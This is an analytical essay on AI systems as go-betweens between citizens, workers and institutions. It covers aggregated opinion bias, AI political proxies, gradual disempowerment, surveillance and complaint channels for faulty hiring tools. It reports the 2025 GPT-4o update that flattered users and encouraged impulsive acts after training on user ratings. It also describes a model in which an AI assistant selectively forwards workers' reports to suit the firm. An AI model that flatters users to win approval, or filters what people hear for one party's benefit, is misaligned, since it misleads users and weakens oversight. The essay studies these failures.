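
A consistent bias in an AI model is worse than the mistakes human intermediaries make in one respect, because averaging many reports doesn't remove it. Suppose 1,000 people give their opinion on a seven-point scale, and a different human intermediary misreports each opinion by about a point in a random direction. The errors largely cancel, so the average is off by only about 0.03 points. If a single AI model shifts every opinion by 0.3 points in the same direction, the average is off by 0.3 points however many people take part. Human intermediaries can share a bias too, as the aides in Congress did, but they rarely all share the same one to the same degree.

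Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a related loss of variety. They cite a study in which the ideas in language models' writing varied less than those in people's, even though models can imitate many styles. If 500 residents ask the same model to help them object to a new road, the council may receive 500 well-written letters that make the same four points. A resident who knows the road would cut off the only route to a clinic might have mentioned it if she had written her own letter, even a clumsier one.

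### When everyone can send ten letters

Writing to an agency used to take time, which limited how many letters it received. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the loss of this limit "congested bureaucracy". Officials can face this problem even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents.

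They compare the problem to a congestion game, in which each person gains by using more of a shared resource but everyone suffers when all of them do. Suppose 1,000 people have a complaint and an office can read 1,000 letters a month. If more letters arrive, the office reads 1,000 of them chosen at random.

| What people send | Letters received | Chance that the office reads anything from someone who sent one letter | Chance for someone who sent ten |
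|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sends one | 1,000 | 100% | – |
| 900 send one, 100 send ten | 1,900 | 53% | Over 99% |
| Everyone sends ten | 10,000 | – | 65% |

Once some people send ten letters, everyone else has a good reason to do the same. When everyone sends ten, each person is less likely to be heard than when everyone sent one.

The office could also use AI to read all 10,000 letters and group those from the same person, so nobody's complaint would go unread. This works if the office can tell who sent each letter. Software that detects AI-written text won't help much, because light editing can defeat it and many honest people now write with AI. A filter strict enough to stop the flood of letters would also reject some from honest people.

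Even if offices could count exactly how many people were complaining, they still couldn't use the effort behind a complaint to judge how much someone cared. Offices may respond to the flood of complaints by making them harder to submit, with longer forms or a paid fast track. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect this to favour people and organisations with the resources to get through, which would undo the advantage AI had given to people who struggle to write.

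Some systems avoid the problem by measuring agreement instead of counting letters. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used to consult the public, people write short statements and vote on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that several groups support. Sending the same statement 500 times doesn't help its author unless other people agree with it. Fake participants could still vote, so a platform like this also needs to check that each participant is a real person.

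### Finding words that a group can accept

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine goes further and writes the statements itself. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) review the 2024 experiments that introduced the machine. Some of these researchers had worked on the experiments.

Participants in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. A simulated election based on these predictions chose the best drafts. The participants voted on those drafts, criticised the winner, and voted again on revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

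An invented example shows why the election matters. Five people discuss whether a benefits office should replace its letters with an app, and the system has drafted three statements.

| Predicted ranking | Persons 1 and 2 | Persons 3 and 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | App only | Letters only | App, with letters on request |
| Second | App, with letters on request | App, with letters on request | App only |
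| Third | Letters only | App only | Letters only |

If the system counted only first choices, the compromise would come last with one vote. But three of the five people prefer it to "app only", and three prefer it to "letters only", so it wins both head-to-head comparisons and the election. This result depends on the system's predictions. If it wrongly predicted that Person 5 would put "app only" first, "app only" would win both its comparisons by three votes to two, and the group might never see the compromise unless someone proposed it at the criticism stage.

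In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority more than its proportional share of weight. The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of people in the UK.

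This is the best evidence so far that AI can do part of a go-between's job better than a person, but the review leaves out how a mediator gathers opinions and manages a live discussion. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to see how a language model turns opinions into a statement. The election makes the process easier to inspect, since anyone can examine the rule for combining rankings or change it to give a minority more say, but the predicted rankings remain harder to check.

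The method is also better suited to settling disagreements than to finding faults. Suppose one of the five people has missed two payments because the office posts her letters to an old address. The other four don't have this problem, so a statement that all five can accept may say only that the office should communicate reliably. Her evidence would help the office most, but a search for common ground is likely to leave it out.

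Lazar and Manuali object on more basic grounds. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce, and that automating them removes that value. They also argue that where people have unequal power and disagree deeply, they need a procedure that everyone can see is fair. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them to help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account. They acknowledge that civil servants are also likely to miss things and show bias when summarising thousands of consultation responses.

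### A representative in every pocket

Bruce Schneier, a writer on security and public policy, argues in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) that elections have the same problem as restaurant menus. A diner with complicated tastes has to choose from a menu because the chef can't talk to every customer. Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins call such choices "lossy bottlenecks", borrowing the term for a communication channel that loses information.

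A vote for a party conveys little of what a voter wants. In information theory, a choice between two parties conveys at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice between five conveys at most 2.3 bits. A voter with views on 100 separate yes-or-no questions would need up to 100 bits to express them all. Schneier imagines an AI system on each person's phone that learns these views and argues for them on the owner's behalf.

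Schneier and Nathan Sanders develop the idea in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an extract from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. At first a proxy might only advise its owner how to vote. Later it could vote for her on hundreds of detailed questions, asking her when it was unsure what she wanted. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and vote on laws together. People with little time or money for politics would then take part as fully as anyone else, if everyone had an equally good proxy.

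A proxy has to guess its owner's opinion on questions she has never considered. Researchers have made some progress. In one project that Lazar and Manuali describe, a model wrote a short list of statements to represent a group's views, and 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy very well. But many people already have a settled opinion on abortion, and a proxy would more often have to answer questions such as how to regulate drainage.

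Mistakes by AI proxies matter most when they favor the same side. Suppose 52 people in 100 support a proposal and proxies misread one person in ten. If they misread supporters and opponents at the same rate, they will report 51.6% support and the proposal will still pass. If they misread one supporter in ten and no opponents, they will report 46.8% and it will fail. A company whose model tends to favor one side could change the result without intending to, and its users would have trouble noticing because each proxy would still be right at least nine times out of ten.

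Schneier and Sanders recognise this danger and suggest that a proxy should test its guesses with its owner, who can then decide how often it should consult her. They also worry that people who leave debate to their proxies will stop forming opinions, or adopt whatever the proxy tells them they believe. Owners need a way to find out when a proxy casts a vote they disagree with, and most people won't check hundreds of votes. A human representative can be wrong about voters too, but journalists and opponents watch what she does.

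### Will people tell an AI the truth?

Most of these proposals assume that people will say what they think. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people may have reasons not to.

Two regional managers each decide how far to expand or cut back. Manager *i* privately knows two things. The first is the local condition, *X<sub>i</sub>*, which is +1 if the region should expand and −1 if it should cut back. The second is a personal leaning, *T<sub>i</sub>*, which is +1 for an eager manager who wants a stronger response than headquarters does, and −1 for a cautious one. An AI assistant, which has the same aims as the firm, knows the overall forecast, *θ*. The firm's target for each manager and the manager's own preferred action are:

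*H<sub>i</sub>* = *θhX<sub>i</sub>* and *D<sub>i</sub>* = (*θh* + *βT<sub>i</sub>*)*X<sub>i</sub>*

Here *h* is how strongly the firm wants managers to respond to the forecast, and *β* is the size of the managers' bias. If *h* and *β* are both 1 and the forecast is 1.5, the firm wants a manager in a growing region to expand by 1.5. An eager manager would prefer 2.5 and a cautious one 0.5.

Both managers lose by straying from their preferred action and by failing to match each other. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is what manager *i* does and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching, that manager's loss is:

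(1 − *γ*)(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *D<sub>i</sub>*)² + *γ*(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>j</sub>*)²

The firm's loss has the same form but uses its own targets. The assistant first announces whatever part of the forecast the firm has decided to reveal. Each manager then sends a report, which nobody can check and which doesn't itself add to the manager's loss. The assistant passes the reports on, and the managers act.

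Sinchaisri and Wang compare three arrangements. The managers can exchange reports directly without the forecast, the assistant can forward their reports unchanged, or it can choose what to forward. Assuming that the firm picks its best policy each time, and that the managers settle on the equilibrium that suits the firm best, they prove that:

firm's loss with selective forwarding ≤ loss with unchanged forwarding ≤ loss with direct exchange

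The second inequality holds because the assistant could always say nothing about the forecast, which would leave the managers where they were with direct exchange. The first also requires that separate processors handle the two managers' reports and that neither can change both. Neither processor, acting on its own, then gains by altering a truthful message, so forwarding everything unchanged is still an option. The ranking therefore guarantees only that the assistant does not harm the firm, though in some cases it makes the firm strictly better off.

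Most of the benefit may also come from the forecast. In one numerical example, revealing the whole forecast cut the firm's loss by about 3.3%. Choosing carefully what to reveal cut it by a further 0.07%, and selective forwarding cut it by another 0.02%. Sinchaisri and Wang note that a human go-between who had the same information and could commit to the same policy would do as well.

Their more useful finding is that what a go-between reveals affects what people tell it. When the forecast is high, a cautious manager gains by claiming to be eager, because this pulls the other manager's action closer to what she wants. With *h* and *β* at 1 and *γ* at 0.2, managers stop reporting their leanings honestly once they expect a forecast above 1.2. In that example, the firm does best to give the exact forecast when it is below about 1.1 or above about 1.3, and otherwise to say only that it lies between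 the two. When told this, the managers expect 1.2 on average and remain honest.

The model is less reassuring about complaints. If matching matters enough (*γ* above about 0.41) and the managers agree with the firm on whether to expand or cut back, the firm prefers that they not reveal their leanings, because each would start to accommodate the other. When matching matters less, the firm's best policy can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly. A firm that controls the go-between can gain by learning less about what its workers want. The reports also go from one manager to the other, not up to headquarters, and nobody in the model tells headquarters that its forecast is wrong.

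### The knowledge of people on the spot

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never run an economy well, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. One example is a caseworker's knowledge of which claimants will be confused by a new form. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and lets a head office process far more information.

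Their model asks whether a head office or local managers should control the branches of a business, such as a chain of cafés. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, the manager should also own the café, because she then has more to gain from learning what the neighbourhood likes. Once the head office can hold that knowledge too, the answer depends on how much the business gains from coordination. With *N* branches, of which the head office can handle *K*, central control is certain to be better when:

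*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here *λ* is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when the head office coordinates the branches, and *α* is the share of that effort's value she could obtain on her own. With ten cafés and an *α* of 0.2, *λ* has to exceed about 2.5 if the head office can handle five of them, but 1.24 is enough if AI lets it handle all ten.

Some companies centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its head office to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each should stock. Both companies could see what customers bought, but a sales record doesn't show what someone asked for and couldn't find. Chatbot conversations could capture some of these requests, since people tell a chatbot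 what they were looking for.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people are still better at handling rare situations, where a model has few examples to learn from, and at reading faces and voices. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. It probably will, but new faults are always rare at first, and a feedback channel is most useful when it catches them early.

They also warn that centralisation may give people less reason to develop their skills. This is a problem for any organisation that hopes to record what its staff know and then do without them. A ministry could record everything its caseworkers have learned about today's forms and then close the counter. When it introduced a new form the next year, no caseworker would see which question made people stop writing, and the ministry would learn of the problem only from claimants who thought to tell the chatbot.

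## Does being heard matter if no one needs to respond?

Even if the ministry's chatbot understands every claimant, and the minister receives an accurate list each Monday of what has gone wrong and how many people it affects, the minister can still ignore the list.

Human go-betweens supply information, but many also have the leverage to make a problem hard to ignore. A slum leader whose petition gets no answer, for example, can take his followers' votes to another party. Caseworkers can refuse to carry out an order. Suppose a welfare office tells 40 caseworkers to send 100 letters each, demanding money that the caseworkers believe people don't owe. If ten refuse, 1,000 letters stay in the office until a manager finds someone else to send them. Caseworkers can also work slowly, talk to a journalist, resign or join a union. Software that sends all 4,000 letters overnight removes their chance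 to object, even if it carefully records the complaints that follow.

Leverage often fails. Robodebt's staff protested and one went to the press, yet the scheme continued for years. An AI caseworker might also refuse an order, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the developer decides which requests a model refuses. A claimant may have some influence over a caseworker she meets or a party that wants her vote, but she has very little over the company that built the model.

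### The same request, with and without a threat

An experiment in China gives the most direct evidence that leverage matters. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, posted requests on the web forums of 2,103 county governments. Each post appeared to come from a citizen asking for help getting Dibao, a payment for people on very low incomes. Some posts added a vague threat of collective action, some threatened to report the county to higher officials, and some said the writer was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party. The researchers assigned these versions at random.

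About a third of counties replied to the plain request. Either threat raised the reply rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, while professing party loyalty made no clear difference. The threat of collective action also made counties more likely to reply publicly. Every version of the request described the same need, so the extra replies came from officials' fear of what might happen next.

The experiment measured replies, which are much easier to give than benefit payments. Even when requests included a threat, more than half got no answer. The result is also evidence against the idea that people need a go-between to have leverage, since anyone with an internet connection could make these threats. A chatbot could write them too, but they would stop working if officials no longer believed that real people might gather outside the building.

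### From needing people to doing without them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove people's leverage over every large institution, without a sudden takeover. It starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's labour and thinking, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. They call this second influence implicit and think it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

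As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, which weakens the implicit influence people have from being needed. Their explicit influence, through spending and voting, then weakens too. People who have lost their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to care what they want. Voters may keep their votes but struggle to judge a law that AI drafted and only AI can explain to them. Where an institution already gains from harming people, AI may help it do so more efficiently.

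The damage can also spread from the economy to politics. A company that grows rich through automation can buy political influence and use it to get rules that make it richer. Kulveit and colleagues make this point in reply to people who expect one institution to restrain another, as when a government regulates companies. A government that depends on those companies for revenue and advice may not want to restrain them. At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and they cannot reverse what has happened.

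The argument is easiest to follow for governments. A state that taxes wages has a reason to want people in work, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that Western states have treated people well because they needed them: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributes the spread of democracy to competition between nations, since countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies. This is an interpretation of history, and moral campaigns or fear of revolution may have mattered as much.

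Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a similar threat they call power concentration. They use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of social power into economic, ideological, military and political sources. In the past, people who lost one kind of power could often use another. When a rich elite captured the government, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear that AI will weaken people's hold on all four at once, by replacing workers, shaping beliefs, cutting the number of soldiers a state needs and making it cheaper to find dissidents. Institutions that come to depend less on citizens may also rely more on the companies that supply their AI.

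### What oil-rich states suggest

No state has ever run without the work of most of its people, so nobody can test these predictions directly. The nearest comparison is rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a large body of research finding weaker democratic accountability in such states, because rulers who don't need to tax people have less reason to bargain with them.

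Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to AI. A government that taxes engineers gains from building schools that produce engineers. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, better schools would bring in no extra money. Drago and Laine argue that the government would then have no financial reason to pay for human teachers, even if parents still wanted them.

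Yet rentier states differ greatly in how their citizens fare. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is richer and far more democratic than either, and has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

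These differences refute the idea that a state will inevitably neglect people whose labour it doesn't need, but they fit the broader claim that a government needs some reason to care. Eibl and Hertog attribute welfare spending in countries such as Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

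Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people for long, because a government with advanced AI could detect a rebellion early and use drones to defeat it. They have more hope for democracy, although few countries are as well governed as Norway. They also note that AI, unlike oil, won't run out, so rulers would have less reason to prepare for a time when they needed people again.

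This evidence is about oil, and it applies to AI only by analogy. Oil often made states rich before they had strong institutions, whereas many countries adopting AI are established democracies. One way to test the analogy is to track where governments get their money. Drago and Laine report that taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If corporate taxes approached those levels because AI profits had replaced wages, the analogy would be much more convincing.

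### Who would still have power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that humanity as a whole loses control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, objects that some people would still own the companies, collect the taxes and hold public office. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human.

Even if this objection holds, most people could still lose out. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, wages make up $60 of every $100 of income and everyone earns the same wage. The other $40 is income from capital, and ten residents own 90% of the capital. Those ten receive $42 in all, and the other 90 share $58. If AI then does all the work and wages disappear, the ten receive $90 and the other 90 share $10. Human beings still receive the whole $100, but the 90 have lost most of their bargaining power.

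The critique accepts that power could become extremely concentrated in this way, but considers it much less likely that literally everyone would be disempowered. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask their own AI systems where things were heading and agree to stop. This is a guess about how a small group of rivals would behave. A claimant whose payments have stopped would be little better off if humans, rather than AI systems, were ignoring her.

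The same critique raises a deeper objection, that people need leverage only over decision-makers who don't care about them. Human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably served people's interests might treat claimants better without any pressure. If developers can build such systems, leverage loses much of its value. But somebody has to decide whose interests the system serves. Responding to a similar argument, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that a well-behaved model can still replace the workers whose cooperation gave citizens leverage over the state.

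### Votes, courts and strikes

People can vote and go to court without having a job or knowing a broker. Two people with disputed debts and no official position did more to stop Robodebt in 2019 than years of warnings from staff. Retired people can't withhold their labour, yet elected governments are often reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. They are an imperfect test, since people who still work also expect to retire, but they show that a group can remain hard to ignore after it stops being economically useful.

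Competition also protects some people. A bank that automates badly may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and it needs those customers even if it no longer needs staff. This helps people who have money and a choice of supplier, but not most benefit claimants.

Intermediaries also did not always use their leverage to help the people they served. Party brokers in Argentina gave favours to voters who made the brokers' followings look large. Voters who no longer need such a broker may gain leverage when he is removed, provided that their votes still count and they can find out whom to blame.

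Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that predictions of gradual disempowerment treat people as spectators. They include many processes that make things worse and hardly any that counteract them. Jedlička points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Those revolts often had only brief effects, but AI now threatens many skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ in how they protect workers, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results.

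Jedlička gives the example of Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use it. They could do this because studios still needed writers. A union whose members have already lost their jobs to AI has no work to withhold, so workers have the most bargaining power before their employer replaces them. The rules they win then may still apply after they lose the power to strike.

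How quickly people respond therefore matters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a slow process would give people time to notice problems and fix them as they arise, with AI's help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that societies had decades to adjust to earlier technologies and may have only years to adjust to AI. They add that the same process can weaken the organisations and public bodies that would have to respond. Neither side has measured how quickly this happens.

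### When a government knows more and gives less

Information alone does not make governments responsive. In China, Xu (2020), *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that local governments treated citizens worse after learning more about them. Beginning in 2001, the Golden Shield Project gave local police population databases, internet monitoring and, later, networks of street cameras. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those still waiting. After a county got the system, its security spending and number of political prisoners rose, while its spending on welfare, farming and other public goods fell.

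Xu's explanation is that rulers who can't tell which citizens might organise a protest have to keep nearly everyone content. Suppose a county has 50 people who would lead a protest and thousands who might join. Officials don't know who the 50 are, so they spend $200,000 on a clinic to keep the thousands content enough to stay home. Surveillance then identifies 40 of the 50, and arresting them costs $80,000. A protest is now unlikely, so officials have one less reason to pay for the clinic.

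The evidence comes from real spending and arrests, but Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on resource income. The police were also looking for opponents, whereas a list of faulty clinics might have led to repairs. An elected government would risk losing votes if it used information the way these counties did. Still, the finding shows that a government can learn more about people and become less willing to spend money on them.

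Governments also need people to act on surveillance, which gives those people some leverage. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's research on the local police and neighbourhood workers who do this in authoritarian states. Governments used to have little idea whether these workers were patrolling and reporting, so an officer who disliked an order could quietly do nothing. Zhang calls the newer arrangement a "two-layer panopticon", in which governments use technology to monitor the officers as well as the citizens. This makes it easier to catch officers who are lazy, corrupt or merciful.

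### Four combinations

Information and leverage can survive or disappear separately. The table gives a real case of each combination.

| | People kept leverage | People lost leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Information reached decision-makers** | Call-centre staff at Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Residents of Chinese counties after the Golden Shield Project |
| **Information was lost on the way** | Voters in Artvin, Turkey, 2019 | People who never answered Robodebt's letters |

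Staff at Commonwealth Bank knew that calls were increasing and had a union that could embarrass the bank, and the bank withdrew the job cuts. The Chinese counties learned more about their residents while making it harder for them to protest.

In Artvin, people whose complaints had gone unanswered could still punish the ruling party by voting against it. But the party couldn't tell from the result which complaints its brokers had thrown away.

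When people never answered Robodebt's letters, the department didn't learn which of them had been out of work for part of the year. It could still demand the money without their cooperation by averaging their income over the year.

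## How do complaints reach the people who can correct a deployed AI system?

People who received a Robodebt letter at least knew the government was demanding money. A job applicant rejected by software may know only that she didn't get an interview. Employers have long sent rejections without reasons, so she has little reason to suspect a fault. She didn't choose the software and may not know it exists.

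Suppose a nurse applies for a job at a hospital that screens applications with AI. The hospital bought the screening tool from a vendor, which built it on a large developer's language model. The vendor instructed the model to look for a licence number made up only of digits. Licence numbers in the nurse's state start with two letters, so the tool marks her as unlicensed and sends her a rejection.

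A recruiter who read her application would probably have recognised the number or phoned her to check. The table traces the fault from the nurse to a regulator and lists the people who might once have noticed it.

| Who could act | What they can see now | Who might have noticed before |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | A rejection without a reason | The nurse, if a recruiter had phoned her |
| The hospital (the deployer) | A candidate marked "unlicensed" | The recruiter who read applications |
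| The vendor | Rejections at every hospital that uses the tool | Support staff who took recruiters' calls |
| The developer of the model | Requests to find a number in a document | Nobody, since there was no model |
| A regulator | Nothing, unless someone complains | An official whom a recruiter or a union rang |

The hospital's record of the case is complete but wrong. It shows the tool rejecting an unlicensed candidate, which is what the hospital bought it to do. Searching the logs for complaints won't help, because the nurse never made one. If the tool wrongly rejects three nurses a month at each of 20 hospitals, the vendor has 60 cases a month. It could spot the pattern more easily than any hospital, but it never deals with nurses and its customers haven't complained.

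Suppose she does find out, because a friend at the hospital looks up her file. The hospital can then interview her, but that doesn't help the other 59 nurses rejected that month. To correct the fault, the hospital has to tell the vendor, and the vendor has to accept that its tool is to blame. The vendor may blame the model instead, and the developer may reply, correctly, that the model followed the vendor's instructions. A regulator might be able to settle the dispute, but the nurse doesn't know which companies to name in a complaint.

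### What a thumbs-up teaches a model

ChatGPT users can send feedback to the developer much more directly. OpenAI both runs the chatbot and trains its models, and users can rate any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these ratings can affect a model. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt and OpenAI scores its responses. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

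Each score combines several "reward signals". Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Another measures whether users like the answer. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

For example, a man might tell ChatGPT about a quarrel with his sister and ask whether to stop speaking to her. One answer suggests he may have misunderstood her, and another says he is right and deserves better. The table uses invented scores between 0 and 1.

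| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User ratings | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 20% | **0.74** | 0.66 |
| Combined score if ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | **0.72** |

Once ratings count for more than a third of the score, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still gives the candid answer a higher score. This can happen without anyone at OpenAI deciding that it should.

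These ratings fit the cybernetic definition of feedback more strictly than most complaints do, because they change the model. They also don't depend on a tired worker remembering the tenth similar case or finding the courage to tell a manager, the steps at which human go-betweens are least reliable. But a thumbs-up doesn't show what the user liked, and no one asks him. His sister, who may lose touch with him because of the answer, can't rate it.

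### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believed the ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

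Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which covered some of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. OpenAI judges these tests by measures such as ratings, preferences between two answers and how people use the product. The users seemed to like the new model.

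That result was less reassuring than it looked because OpenAI had used ratings both to train the model and, among other measures, to test it. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI researchers had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's release process had no test for it.

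The company therefore had to choose between encouraging numbers and its testers' vague unease. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. Like the customer who says that her bill has gone mad, the testers had noticed something real, but nobody could check it without further questions. A test that compared how often the old and new models agreed with a mistaken user might have measured the problem they had noticed.

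This is easier to see in hindsight. Testers presumably also have doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that held back every such update would withhold some improvements. But OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days, with little harm, while it looked into the testers' doubts.

OpenAI corrected the model quickly. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up and said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

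OpenAI restored the old version for everyone about five days after the release began, while Robodebt's staff waited years for a correction. Three things helped OpenAI, none of which applies to the nurse. Automation made the correction faster, since a company can replace a model everywhere in a day but a ministry can't retrain thousands of caseworkers overnight. OpenAI also controlled the whole path from the rating button to the model, and the people who saw the fault were its own users, who could describe it in public.

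OpenAI promised changes in both accounts. In the first, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release even when the numbers looked good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates. Announcing updates helps people notice faults, because someone who finds ChatGPT strangely flattering can check whether the company has changed it.

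All of this comes from OpenAI, which had reasons to present a public embarrassment as an honest mistake. The company did admit that it went ahead despite its own testers' doubts, but it wrote less about the people whom a flattered user might have harmed. A measure of long-term satisfaction would capture the man's regret if he later missed his sister, but not his sister's.

### Two complaints and 17 potential violations

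New York City's Local Law 144 addresses some of what could go wrong for people in the nurse's position. It applies to certain automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of such tools. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post the results and tell candidates that they are using it.

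The audits compare how a tool treats people of different races and sexes, so they wouldn't detect a tool that rejected people because of their age. They also wouldn't detect the fault with the licence numbers unless it affected one race or sex more than another.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement, during which the department received two complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

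To check whether two complaints in a city with millions of workers meant that nearly every employer obeyed the law, the Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. They found 17 potential violations, while the department had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance templates.

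According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. A rejected candidate could hardly have complained about most of these. Even if she knew about the tool and found the published audit, she would have no way to tell that the auditor was too close to the vendor.

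The 17 are potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one, so the figure doesn't mean that over half the companies broke the law. Researchers had identified the 32 companies from bias audits the companies had already published, so an employer that used a hiring tool and told nobody would not have been among them. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and candidates are often unaware that AI is screening them.

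People who wanted to complain faced other obstacles. The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's general helpline. Most of their test calls never reached the department, and operators often sent them to other agencies. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so a manager looking at the totals would not have known about them.

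This channel failed at nearly every one of the six steps from fault to correction. Candidates didn't notice the tool, those who did had trouble reporting it, and the helpline lost or mislabelled what they reported. Officials could therefore learn almost nothing from a lack of complaints.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions and proper tracking of complaints. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Better complaint handling will help candidates who already know what to complain about, but the department will still depend on them to find the faults.

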